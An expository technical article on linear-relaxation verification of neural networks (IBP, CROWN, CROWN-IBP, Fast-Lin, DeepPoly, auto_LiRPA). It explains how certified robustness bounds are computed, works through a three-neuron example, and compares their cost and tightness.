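# CROWN-IBP and LiRPA: computing linear bounds on neural networks, training with them, and using the published models as certification baselines

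## The robustness question and the simplest bound

Linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) is a family of methods for proving that a neural network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given region. CROWN is its best-known algorithm. CROWN-IBP is a training method that computes a fast version of such a proof at every training step, so that properties of the finished network are easy to prove. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on image classifiers, where the goal is to prove that no small change to an image changes the label.

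An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make a network misclassify an input it would otherwise get right. Ordinary classifiers are very vulnerable to such changes. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a standard classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It mislabelled 0.65% of the test images, but 99.57% when an attack could shift every pixel by up to 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

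### Stating the property

A classifier $f$ takes a list of numbers $x$ (for an image, the pixel values) and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Let $x_0$ be a test image and $y$ its true class. The perturbation radius ε is how far each input value may move, so the allowed inputs are

$$S(x_0,\varepsilon)=\{x : \|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

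The ℓ∞ norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries. The set is therefore a box of half-width ε centred on the original image, and every pixel can change by the full ε at once. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255. Colour values come in steps of 1/255, so the larger radius allows up to eight steps up or down in each channel of each pixel. The box is a fairly arbitrary convention. It leaves out most rotations, stickers and changes of lighting, so a certificate for the box gives no assurance about them.

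The margin against a wrong class $i$ is the true class's score minus the score of class $i$. The prediction is robust if every margin stays positive over the whole box. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, write all the margins at once as $Cf(x)$, where the specification matrix $C$ depends only on the label. In the row for a wrong class $i$ it has a 1 in the true class's column, a −1 in column $i$ and zeros elsewhere. With three classes, the first of them true,

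$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&-1&0\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the scores (5, 3, 1) become (0, 2, 4). The leading zero compares the true class with itself and carries no information.

Multiplying $C$ into the last layer before computing the bounds makes them tighter. Suppose the last layer computes the scores $f_1=h$ and $f_2=h-1$ from a neuron $h$ that lies in [0, 2]. Bounding the two scores separately gives $f_1\ge 0$ and $f_2\le 1$, which only guarantees a margin $f_1-f_2$ of at least −1 and so doesn't show that $f_1$ is always larger. If we multiply $C$ in first, $h$ cancels and the margin is exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues call this eliding the last layer. In one of their comparisons, on MNIST at radius 0.4, it lowered the worst-case error bound by 3.88 percentage points for their smallest network and by less for bigger ones.

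The same form covers any linear inequality on the outputs, not only image labels. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which take inputs such as the distance, angle and speed of an intruding aircraft. It proved, for example, that one network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

### What an attack can show and what a proof can show

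Whether the network is robust depends only on the sign of $m^*$, the smallest value that any margin takes anywhere in the box. An attack evaluates the network at chosen points of the box. Every margin it finds is at or above $m^*$, so a single negative one disproves robustness. A verifier computes a number that can never exceed $m^*$, so a positive result proves robustness. Such a lower bound is called *sound*, even if it is far below $m^*$. If the attack finds only positive margins and the verifier returns a negative bound, we still don't know whether the network is robust.

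The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at some point in the box, takes a step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, moves any pixel that has left the box back to the boundary, and repeats this many times, usually from several random starts. The loss over the box has many local peaks, so the search can end on a low one. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts found no change of label for an image of an eight at a radius of 0.1. Exhaustive search then found a perturbed image inside the same box that the network labels a two. This was a small convolutional network on MNIST, one of the easiest targets in the field, so a failed attack on a larger network is even weaker evidence of safety.

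The two kinds of answer give two accuracies over a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at radius ε. Papers often report its complement, the verified error. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly when attacked with PGD. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. The figures below are calculated from the error rates that Gowal and colleagues report for three of their networks. They trained two with interval bound propagation (IBP), a bound explained later in this section, and the third on PGD examples, a practice known as adversarial training.

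| Network | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, trained with IBP | 91.95% | 93.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, trained with IBP | 32.04% | 34.77% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, trained on PGD examples | nothing proved | 96.27% |

The network in the bottom row may well be the more robust of the two MNIST models, and its accuracy under attack is higher. But the exact solver could not finish within its time limit, so the network's robust accuracy is only known to lie between zero and 96.27%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes this as the general pattern for adversarial training, which produces networks that hold up well against attacks but are hard to verify formally. The width of the bracket therefore depends on the network as well as on the tools.

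Weak tools widen the gap between the lower and upper limits on robust accuracy, but both limits remain valid. Gowal and colleagues gave their solver ten minutes per image, then fell back on an approximate method, and counted an image as attackable if both failed. Their certified accuracies may therefore be too low, but they are still correct lower limits. A weak attack gives an upper limit that is correct but too high.

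### Why verifiers do not simply compute the minimum

Most networks in this literature use the ReLU activation function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. A ReLU neuron is either active and passes its input through, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and a linear program can find the smallest margin quickly. But with $n$ ReLUs, a solver may have to treat $2^n$ subproblems, as Katz and colleagues point out, and they also saw this growth in practice. Their networks had 300 ReLUs each, while the largest CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues has about 230,000 hidden units.

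Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to remove this worst case. A method that always solved the problem in polynomial time would do the same for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found no such method. Proving robustness means establishing that no violating input exists. The usual citation for NP-completeness is Katz and colleagues. Their theorem is correct, but both halves of their proof had errors, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

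For the problem to be in NP, every "yes" answer needs a short certificate. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the violating input and running the network on it, but they did not explain why that input should have a short description, and a real number can need any number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of every ReLU, which takes one bit each, and solve the rest with linear programming. Their argument also shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are.

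The hardness half of the proof encodes 3SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, as a network whose inputs should be near 0 for "false" and near 1 for "true". To keep inputs away from the middle, Katz and colleagues added a small circuit that computes $\max(0,\delta-x)+\max(0,x-1+\delta)$ for a tiny δ, and required its output to lie in [0, δ]. But at $x=0.5$ the output is 0, which is allowed, so the circuit does not exclude the middle. Sälzer and Lange fix the construction and show that verification remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

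Verifiers respond to this in two ways. A *complete* verifier settles every case if it has enough time. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, is complete, and so is the mixed-integer solver behind the table above, which treats each ReLU's state as a 0/1 variable. An *incomplete* verifier replaces the network with something simpler that covers at least all of its behaviour, bounds that, and may return "unknown". This is acceptable because, as *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) observes, certification does not require showing when a network is *not* robust, but it leaves some true properties unproved. The two approaches have since largely merged. The strongest complete verifiers now run an incomplete one inside branch and bound, a search that splits an undecided case into subcases and bounds each until none remains undecided. Even so, Kaulen, Shavit and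 Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that hard properties often remain undecided within a reasonable computing budget.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest incomplete verifier computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) introduced it to network training in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, as one of several "abstract domains", shapes that enclose every value a layer can take. They called it the Box domain, but it is now usually known as interval bound propagation, the name Gowal and colleagues used.

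An affine layer (fully connected or convolutional) computes $z=Wh+b$, where $h$ holds the previous layer's outputs. Suppose each $h_j$ lies in an interval with lower limit $\underline h_j$ and upper limit $\overline h_j$. Describe the intervals by their centres and radii,

$$\mu=\frac{\overline h+\underline h}{2},\qquad r=\frac{\overline h-\underline h}{2}.$$

The layer's output then lies within

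$$W\mu+b\;\pm\;|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because $h_j$ can move by up to $r_j$ in either direction, which moves $z_i$ by up to $|W_{ij}|r_j$, and in the worst case every $h_j$ moves in whichever direction hurts. For a single output neuron this range is exact, provided that the previous layer's outputs really can vary independently.

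Activation functions are even easier. ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input increases, so the smallest output comes from the lower limit and the largest from the upper one:

$$\underline h'=\sigma(\underline z),\qquad \overline h'=\sigma(\overline z).$$

The limits $\underline z$ and $\overline z$, on a neuron's value before the activation function, are its pre-activation bounds. Later methods need them too.

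The procedure starts from an input box with centre $x_0$ and radius ε in every coordinate, and computes limits on the margins. It takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, one that multiplies the centres by $W$ and one that multiplies the radii by $|W|$. Gowal and colleagues switch to centres and radii at each affine layer, and back to lower and upper limits at each activation, because carrying the limits directly would take four matrix multiplications per layer instead of two.

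Every step of IBP is exact for one neuron taken alone, but looseness arises when the limits pass from one layer to the next. The limits on a layer describe a box, and the next step treats every point of that box as possible, including combinations of values that no input can produce. This happens because IBP does not track how neurons depend on the same inputs. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) gives a small example in which the Box domain's output region is larger than that of a hybrid zonotope, a shape that can retain linear relations between variables. The looseness also compounds, because each affine layer can multiply the largest radius by as much as the largest row sum of $|W|$, whether or not the network's real outputs spread out that far.

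### Network A

A network with three ReLUs is enough to show all of this, and later procedures can start from the same numbers. Call it Network A. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over [−1, 1], so the original input is (0, 0) and ε is 1. It computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$
$$h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1),\qquad m=1.5-h_3.$$

There are two classes and hence a single margin $m$. The prediction is robust if $m>0$ over the whole box.

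IBP begins with centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its absolute value has two rows of (1, 1). The pre-activations therefore have centre 0 and radius 2, which puts both in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns this into [0, 2] for $h_1$ and for $h_2$, that is, centre 1 and radius 1. The third pre-activation $h_1+h_2-1$ has centre 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies in [−1, 3], and $h_3$ lies in [0, 3]. Subtracting from 1.5 gives

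$$-1.5\le m\le 1.5.$$

The lower limit is negative, and IBP returns "unknown".

Finding the exact minimum of $m$ takes four cases, one for each combination of states of $h_1$ and $h_2$. If both are active, $h_1+h_2=(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only $h_1$ is active, the sum is $x_1+x_2$, which is also at most 2. If only $h_2$ is active, the sum is $x_1-x_2$, which has the same bound. If neither is active, the sum is 0. So $h_1+h_2$ is at most 2, $h_3$ is at most 1, and $m$ is at least 0.5, which means the network is robust. Every point on the edge $x_1=1$, including (1, 1), attains this minimum.

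IBP missed this because its worst case needs $h_1$ and $h_2$ to both equal 2, which requires $x_1+x_2=2$ and $x_1-x_2=2$. The only solution is $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0$, a point well outside the box. An attack would not have settled the question either. At best, PGD would find a point where the margin is 0.5, and we would then know only that the true minimum lies between −1.5 and 0.5. The case analysis, which is a small example of a complete verifier, did settle it. It took four cases for two neurons, and each additional neuron whose state is uncertain can double that number.

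IBP is often close to useless on a network that wasn't trained with it in mind. But the looseness of its bounds depends on the network, so training can reduce it. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to have good IBP bounds, then compared the verified error from IBP alone with the figure from their much slower exact solver. Using only two numbers per neuron, IBP proved nearly everything the solver could on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (68.44% verified error, against 67.96% from the solver) and on MNIST at 0.3 (8.21% against 8.05%). The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 2/255, with 55.88% from IBP and 49.98% from the solver.

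LiRPA methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input, which IBP discards. In Network A, $x_2$ enters $h_1$ with a plus sign and $h_2$ with a minus sign, so the two terms can cancel if the bound is still written in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$. LiRPA therefore replaces every ReLU by a pair of straight lines that enclose it and bounds each output by linear functions of the input. CROWN obtains these functions by substituting backward from the output to the input. CROWN-IBP takes the pre-activation bounds of the intermediate layers from IBP and runs one CROWN pass for the margins only, which makes it fast enough to repeat throughout training. A pretrained certified model is the released weights of a network trained this way, published with the dataset, the radius and the certified accuracy that the researchers measured. The file contains no proof, so users have to run a verifier on each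 image at the chosen radius, and the certified accuracy depends on which verifier they use. On the 2/255 network above, switching from IBP to the exact solver raises the certified accuracy from 44.12% to 50.02% with the same weights.

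## Computing linear bounds with CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN. For each margin $m$ it finds a row of coefficients $g$ and a constant $c$ such that

$$m(x)\ge g\,x+c\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

Minimising a linear function over a box takes one line of arithmetic, so nearly all the work goes into finding $g$ and $c$. (Huan Zhang is the first author of both the CROWN paper and the later CROWN-IBP paper.)

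### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

CROWN needs lower and upper bounds $l$ and $u$ on the pre-activation value $z of every hidden neuron before it can start. Either IBP or CROWN itself can supply these bounds. The choice affects the amount of computation and the tightness of the result, but for now we assume the bounds are given.

If $l\ge 0$, the neuron outputs $z$ for every allowed input, and if $u\le 0$, it always outputs 0. Such a neuron is called stable. It is already linear over the box, so replacing it with $z$ or 0 introduces no error. All the looseness comes from unstable neurons, those with $l<0<u$. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that more than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable.

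For an unstable neuron, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, the points $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this chord between $l$ and $u$. The chord is also the tightest linear upper bound, because any line that is below it somewhere in the interval is also below it at $l$ or $u$, where the chord meets the graph.

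The lower line is $\alpha z$, and any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. No single slope is best everywhere, because a steep line fits well on the right of zero and badly on the left. Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU. That area is

$$\tfrac12\left(\alpha\,l^2+(1-\alpha)\,u^2\right),$$

which is linear in α, so its minimum is always at one of the two extremes. Setting α = 1 leaves $l^2/2$, and α = 0 leaves $u^2/2$. CROWN's rule follows: α = 1 when $u$ exceeds $|l|$, otherwise 0. For a neuron in [−1, 3], the areas are 0.5 with α = 1 and 4.5 with α = 0. When $u=|l|$ the area is the same either way. The CROWN paper then sets α to 1 and the CROWN-IBP paper sets it to 0.

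The area rule is a heuristic that treats each neuron separately and ignores how that neuron affects the margin. Lyu and colleagues point out that a smaller area does not guarantee a tighter final bound, although it usually gives one on normally trained networks. Later methods optimise the slopes instead.

CROWN keeps a single lower line for each neuron, although $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ge z$ both hold. Together with the chord, these two inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. But the next step needs one linear expression per neuron, and choosing between two lower lines at each of $n$ neurons could give $2^n$ combinations to carry through the network.

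### Substituting backward from the margin

We write the network as $z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)}$ and $h^{(k)}=\mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(k)})$, where $k$ runs over the $L$ layers and $h^{(0)}=x$. The last layer has no ReLU, and we multiply the specification matrix $C$ into it beforehand. Each margin is then a linear function of the last hidden layer, $m=g\,h^{(L-1)}+c$, where $g$ is a row of $W^{(L)}$. We still need to express the margin in terms of $x$.

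Take one hidden neuron $h_j$ with coefficient $g_j$. If $g_j$ is positive, a smaller $h_j$ gives a smaller margin, so we replace $h_j$ by its lower line. If $g_j$ is negative, a larger $h_j$ gives a smaller margin, and we use the upper line. Either way the new expression cannot exceed $m$ for any allowed input. For an unstable neuron, the coefficient on $z_j$ becomes

$$a_j=\begin{cases}g_j\,\alpha_j & \text{if } g_j\ge 0,\\[4pt] g_j\,\dfrac{u_j}{u_j-l_j} & \text{if } g_j<0,\end{cases}$$

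and each neuron with a negative coefficient also contributes the constant part of its upper line:

$$c\;\leftarrow\; c-\sum_{j\text{ unstable},\;g_j<0} g_j\,\frac{u_j\,l_j}{u_j-l_j}.$$

Every term of that sum lowers $c$. A stable neuron keeps $a_j=g_j$ if it is active and gets $a_j=0$ if it is inactive. The affine layer underneath needs no approximation, since we can substitute its formula directly:

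$$g\;\leftarrow\; a\,W^{(k)},\qquad c\;\leftarrow\; c+a\,b^{(k)}.$$

Now $g$ multiplies the previous layer's outputs, and the two substitutions repeat until $g$ multiplies the input. Computing an upper bound follows the same procedure with the two lines swapped.

The sign test applies to the accumulated coefficient $g_j$, which may differ in sign from any given weight in the network. When a neuron affects the margin along several paths, the product $a\,W^{(k)}$ adds up their contributions before we bound the neuron, so opposing effects can cancel. IBP has no such step. The sign of $g_j$ can also differ between wrong classes, so the same neuron can need its upper line for one class and its lower line for another, and each margin has its own row of coefficients.

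At the end, each input value moves to whichever end of its interval makes $g\,x$ smaller:

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(g\,x+c)=g\,x_0-\varepsilon\|g\|_1+c.$$

The ℓ1 norm $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If the allowed inputs satisfy $\|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon$ for another norm, Hölder's inequality gives the same formula with the dual norm $\|g\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$. For ℓ2 perturbations the dual norm is also ℓ2. For ℓ1 perturbations it is ℓ∞, because the worst case puts the whole perturbation on the input value whose coefficient is largest in absolute value. The pre-activation bounds must be valid for the same region. IBP can compute them by applying the dual-norm formula at the first affine layer and ordinary interval arithmetic after that.

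The word *backward* in the names of these methods often causes confusion, because the procedure resembles the backpropagation used to compute gradients. Both work from the output to the input, multiplying by the weight matrices. But a gradient describes the network near one point, while $g$ and $c$ give a bound over the whole box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a verifier built on CROWN, states that one such bounding pass takes about as long as a backward gradient pass.

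For Network A, take the pre-activation bounds from IBP: [−2, 2] for the two neurons in the first layer and [−1, 3] for the third neuron. The margin is $1.5-h_3$, so the coefficient of $h_3$ is −1 and we need its upper line, which has slope 3/4:

$$h_3\le 0.75\big((h_1+h_2-1)+1\big)=0.75\,(h_1+h_2),$$
$$m\ge 1.5-0.75\,h_1-0.75\,h_2.$$

The new coefficients are negative too, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ also get their upper lines, this time with slope 1/2:

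$$h_1\le 0.5\,(x_1+x_2+2),\qquad h_2\le 0.5\,(x_1-x_2+2).$$

Their sum is $x_1+2$. The input $x_2$ has cancelled, and

$$m\ge 1.5-0.75\,(x_1+2)=-0.75\,x_1.$$

Over the box, this is smallest at $x_1=1$, where $h_3$ can be at most 2.25 and $m\ge-0.75$. This bound is better than IBP's −1.5, but it is negative, so the result is still "unknown".

### Two sources of pre-activation bounds

The backward pass can use limits $l$ and $u$ from any method, as long as they are valid. The resulting bound on the margin is sound, and tighter limits usually make it tighter because the two lines then lie closer to the ReLU.

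The calculation above gives the CROWN-IBP bound, because it took all its limits from IBP and made one backward pass for the margin. Full CROWN computes the limits for every hidden layer with separate backward passes. The first layer's pre-activation values are linear in the input, so the formula for the minimum over the box gives their exact limits. CROWN then treats the second layer as the output and makes one backward pass for its neurons' lower limits and another for their upper limits. The third layer uses the limits from the first two, and so on up to the margins. *Certified but Private* (2026), which develops zero-knowledge proofs for such guarantees, describes the process as recursive calls to CROWN for all earlier layers.

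In Network A only the third neuron can benefit, because [−2, 2] is already exact for the other two. Its pre-activation value is $h_1+h_2-1$. The upper lines give

$$h_1+h_2-1\le (x_1+2)-1=x_1+1\le 2,$$

where IBP had 3. For the lower limit both coefficients are positive, so the lower lines apply. Here $u=|l|=2$, and with α = 0 the lower limit is −1. The range narrows from [−1, 3] to [−1, 2], the slope of the upper line for $h_3$ falls to 2/3, and

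$$h_3\le \tfrac23\,(h_1+h_2)\le\tfrac23\,(x_1+2)\le 2,\qquad m\ge -0.5.$$

Breaking the tie with α = 1 would have given a lower limit of −3 on the third neuron, looser than IBP's −1. The bound on the margin would have stayed the same, because the upper line passes through $(u,u)$ for any $l$.

| Method | Range of $h_1+h_2-1$ | Upper limit on $h_3$ | Lower limit on $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−1, 3] | 3 | −1.5 |
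| CROWN-IBP | [−1, 3] | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| Full CROWN | [−1, 2] | 2 | −0.5 |
| Exact | [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.5 |

The whole gap between full CROWN and the exact answer comes from the first layer. At $x_1=1$ the two upper lines add up to 3, but $h_1+h_2$ is 2. CROWN-IBP is looser by a further 0.25 at $h_3$, because its chord extends to 3, a value the neuron never reaches. A different α would not help, since neither bound on $m$ uses a lower line. Network A is robust, but none of these three methods can prove it.

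Some methods compromise between the two sources of limits. Lyu and colleagues propose stopping each backward pass after a fixed number of layers and inserting the linear bounds already computed for the layer where it stops. If every pass goes back only one layer, they call the method linear bound propagation (LBP), and its computation grows linearly with depth. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) suggests using tight methods in the early layers and ones that need less computation deeper in the network.

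### What the bounds cost

Suppose the network has $L$ layers of $n$ neurons each, and $n_L$ outputs. An ordinary forward pass multiplies a vector by an $n\times n$ matrix at each layer, which takes $O(Ln^2)$ operations. IBP also takes $O(Ln^2)$ operations.

CROWN-IBP adds one backward pass for the $n_L$ margins. The coefficients form an $n_L\times n$ matrix, and multiplying it by a weight matrix takes $n_L n^2$ operations. Over $L$ layers this takes $O(Ln^2\,n_L)$ operations, roughly as many as one forward pass per class.

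Full CROWN has to do this for the hidden neurons as well. When layer $k$ takes the place of the output, there are $n$ rows of coefficients instead of $n_L$, so each multiplication takes $n^3$ operations, and there are about $k$ layers to go back through. Summing over all the hidden layers gives

$$n^3\,(1+2+\dots+(L-2))=O(L^2n^3).$$

With the final pass for the margins, the total is $O(L^2n^3+Ln^2\,n_L)=O\big(Ln^2(Ln+n_L)\big)$. Full CROWN therefore takes about $Ln$ times as much computation as a forward pass, and CROWN-IBP takes about $n_L$ times as much. For a CIFAR-10 network in the CROWN paper with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, these factors are about 7,000 and 10, ignoring constants.

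Measured times differ much less than the operation counts, probably because a graphics card carries out much of a large matrix product in parallel. Lyu and colleagues timed the methods on a normally trained MNIST classifier with one GTX TITAN X graphics card. The average time per image was 0.006 seconds for IBP, 0.011 for CROWN-IBP, 0.027 for LBP and 0.25 for CROWN. CROWN-IBP therefore took less than twice as long as IBP, while CROWN took about 23 times as long as CROWN-IBP. That difference still matters in training, which has to bound every image again in every epoch. At these speeds, going through MNIST's 60,000 training images one at a time would take 11 minutes with CROWN-IBP and more than four hours with CROWN.

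Memory is often the tighter limit. Full CROWN stores a coefficient matrix between pairs of layers, which can be very wide in a convolutional network. A matrix between two layers of 50,000 neurons has 2.5 billion entries, or 10 GB at four bytes each. In Lyu and colleagues' implementation, CROWN needed more than 12 GB to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. On DM-large, the largest of Gowal and colleagues' architectures, it didn't fit on the GPU and took about half an hour per image on a CPU.

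According to the CROWN-IBP paper, full CROWN also has difficulty with convolutions, because it has to multiply the matrices of two neighbouring convolutional layers and graphics cards have no efficient operation for doing this directly from the layers' kernels. Existing implementations either wrote out at least one of the layers as a full matrix or used sparse matrices, and both were slow. CROWN-IBP avoids this by starting from the specification layer, which is small and fully connected. Passing its few rows back through a convolution is a transposed convolution, which deep learning libraries already do quickly.

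### Fast-Lin, the convex adversarial polytope and DeepPoly

Several groups derived nearly the same bound at about the same time, from quite different starting points. All of them use the chord as the upper line for an unstable ReLU, but their lower lines differ.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented Fast-Lin a few months before CROWN. Like CROWN, Fast-Lin computes pre-activation bounds layer by layer and substitutes backward, but its lower line is always parallel to the upper one, with slope $u/(u-l)$. The coefficients are therefore the same for lower and upper limits, and only the constants differ, so both can use one matrix. However, the lower line fits the ReLU less well. The area between them is $u|l|/2$, which is never smaller than the area under CROWN's rule. For a neuron in [−1, 3], it is 1.5 instead of 0.5.

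The CROWN paper compares the two methods on the same networks and images by the largest radius each can certify. This radius has to be found by binary search because the lines change with ε, which rules out a direct formula. On large networks, CROWN's radii were 19 to 26% larger, and it took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.0082 to 0.0100. That is a worthwhile gain, but attacks on the same network needed an average radius of 0.13 in Weng and colleagues' experiments. The true average radius therefore lies between 0.01 and 0.13, and changing the lower line narrows that range only slightly.

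In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) define the adversarial polytope as the set of all outputs that the network can produce from inputs in the box. They enclose it in a larger convex set by allowing each unstable neuron to take any value in the triangle described earlier. Minimising a margin over this set is a linear program, which is still too slow to solve for every image and class. But every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original's minimum. Wong and Kolter show that this dual has the form of a backward network almost identical to the one used for backpropagation, with one free variable between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron.

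That free variable is the slope α of the lower line. Wong and Kolter set it to $u/(u-l)$, as Fast-Lin does, partly because this makes the whole backward pass linear. Weng and colleagues remark that two entirely different frameworks led to the same procedure for computing each layer's bounds. CROWN's slopes of 0 and 1 are also feasible in Wong and Kolter's dual. So for ReLU networks, the convex adversarial polytope as Wong and Kolter implemented it gives the same bound as Fast-Lin, and CROWN differs from both only in α.

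Changing α can greatly change the verified error. The CROWN-IBP paper compares the two bounds on a small convolutional MNIST network at a radius of 0.2 and reports a verified error of 45.37% with the convex adversarial polytope and 24.17% with CROWN. This network was trained with IBP, which is a special case because plain IBP does better than either bound.

DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of computer programs. For each neuron, it stores a lower and an upper limit, and a lower and an upper linear expression in terms of earlier neurons. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes how DeepPoly computes the limits. For a lower limit, it replaces each neuron in an expression with that neuron's lower expression if its coefficient is positive or zero,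 and with its upper expression if the coefficient is negative, layer by layer until only inputs remain. This is the same procedure as CROWN's backward substitution, and the two methods are mathematically the same for ReLU networks. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, groups them together as methods with an adjustable lower line, unlike Fast-Lin, whose lower line is parallel to the upper one.

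In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) put all of these methods into one framework that covers both the direct and dual approaches. To measure how much tightness the shortcuts lose, they used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. The exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between the fast bounds and PGD attacks. Most of the remaining looseness therefore comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, and even the best choice of lower lines would not remove it.

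The name "CROWN" does not always identify the relaxation used. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites the CROWN paper for the ReLU relaxation in its SecureCROWN system, but the lower line it gives has slope $u/(u-l)$, which is Fast-Lin's. Comparing published "CROWN" figures therefore requires checking which slope produced each one.

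### Relaxing a smooth activation

Fast-Lin and Wong and Kolter's method rely on ReLU being made of two straight pieces. CROWN needs only two lines that enclose the activation function between $l$ and $u$. The CROWN paper gives such lines for the sigmoid, tanh and arctan, which are all convex to the left of zero and concave to the right.

Take the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $l\ge 0$, the curve is concave over the whole interval. The chord between its ends lies below it and serves as the lower line, and a tangent at any point in the interval serves as the upper line. If $u\le 0$, the curve is convex and the roles are reversed. If the interval contains zero, neither rule works on its own. The upper line then starts at the left end of the curve, $(l,\sigma(l))$, and touches the curve at a point $d\ge 0$ where

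$$\frac{\sigma(d)-\sigma(l)}{d-l}=\sigma'(d).$$

This equation has no closed-form solution, but a binary search finds $d$ quickly. If $d$ is greater than $u$, the chord is a valid upper line and replaces the tangent line. The lower line mirrors this construction, passing through the right end of the curve and touching it at a point left of zero.

For a neuron in [−2, 2] the search gives $d\approx 0.92$, and the lines are approximately

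$$0.204\,z+0.472\;\le\;\sigma(z)\;\le\;0.204\,z+0.528,$$

with the constants rounded outward so that both inequalities still hold. The two lines are only 0.056 apart. IBP would place the output anywhere in [0.119, 0.881], an interval about 14 times as wide, and it would lose the connection with $z$ as well.

The backward pass works as before, except that the lower line also has a constant term, which we add to $c$ whenever a coefficient is positive. In the CROWN paper's experiments on large networks, bounding the smooth activations took 16 to 40% longer than bounding ReLU networks of the same size. The average certified ℓ∞ radius on MNIST was 0.021 for a sigmoid network and 0.026 for a ReLU network. The two networks were trained separately, so the difference may have little to do with how tightly the lines fit.

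The same method works for functions with more than one input and for networks that are not a simple chain of layers. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* lists multiplication, division and trigonometric functions among the operations that its verifier supports. Each operation needs a quick way to compute a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound from limits on its inputs.

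## Bounding any architecture with auto_LiRPA

The backward pass described so far works on a chain of layers, where each layer's output goes only to the next one. Many networks connect their layers in other ways. For example, a residual network adds a block's input back to the block's output, and a Transformer multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input. Researchers at first extended LiRPA by hand, with separate derivations for residual networks, recurrent networks and Transformers. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, replaced these derivations with a single algorithm for any network made of supported operations. They released it as auto_LiRPA, a library for the deep learning framework PyTorch. They compare the earlier derivations to the work researchers did before automatic differentiation, when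 they had to implement each network's gradients by hand.

### One rule per operation

A computational graph has a node for each operation and an edge from each node to every node that uses its result. For each type of operation, the library has a rule that bounds the result above and below by linear functions of the operation's inputs. These bounds are exact for affine operations. For activation functions, they are the two lines described in the previous section, and for nonlinear operations with two varying inputs, they are a pair of planes.

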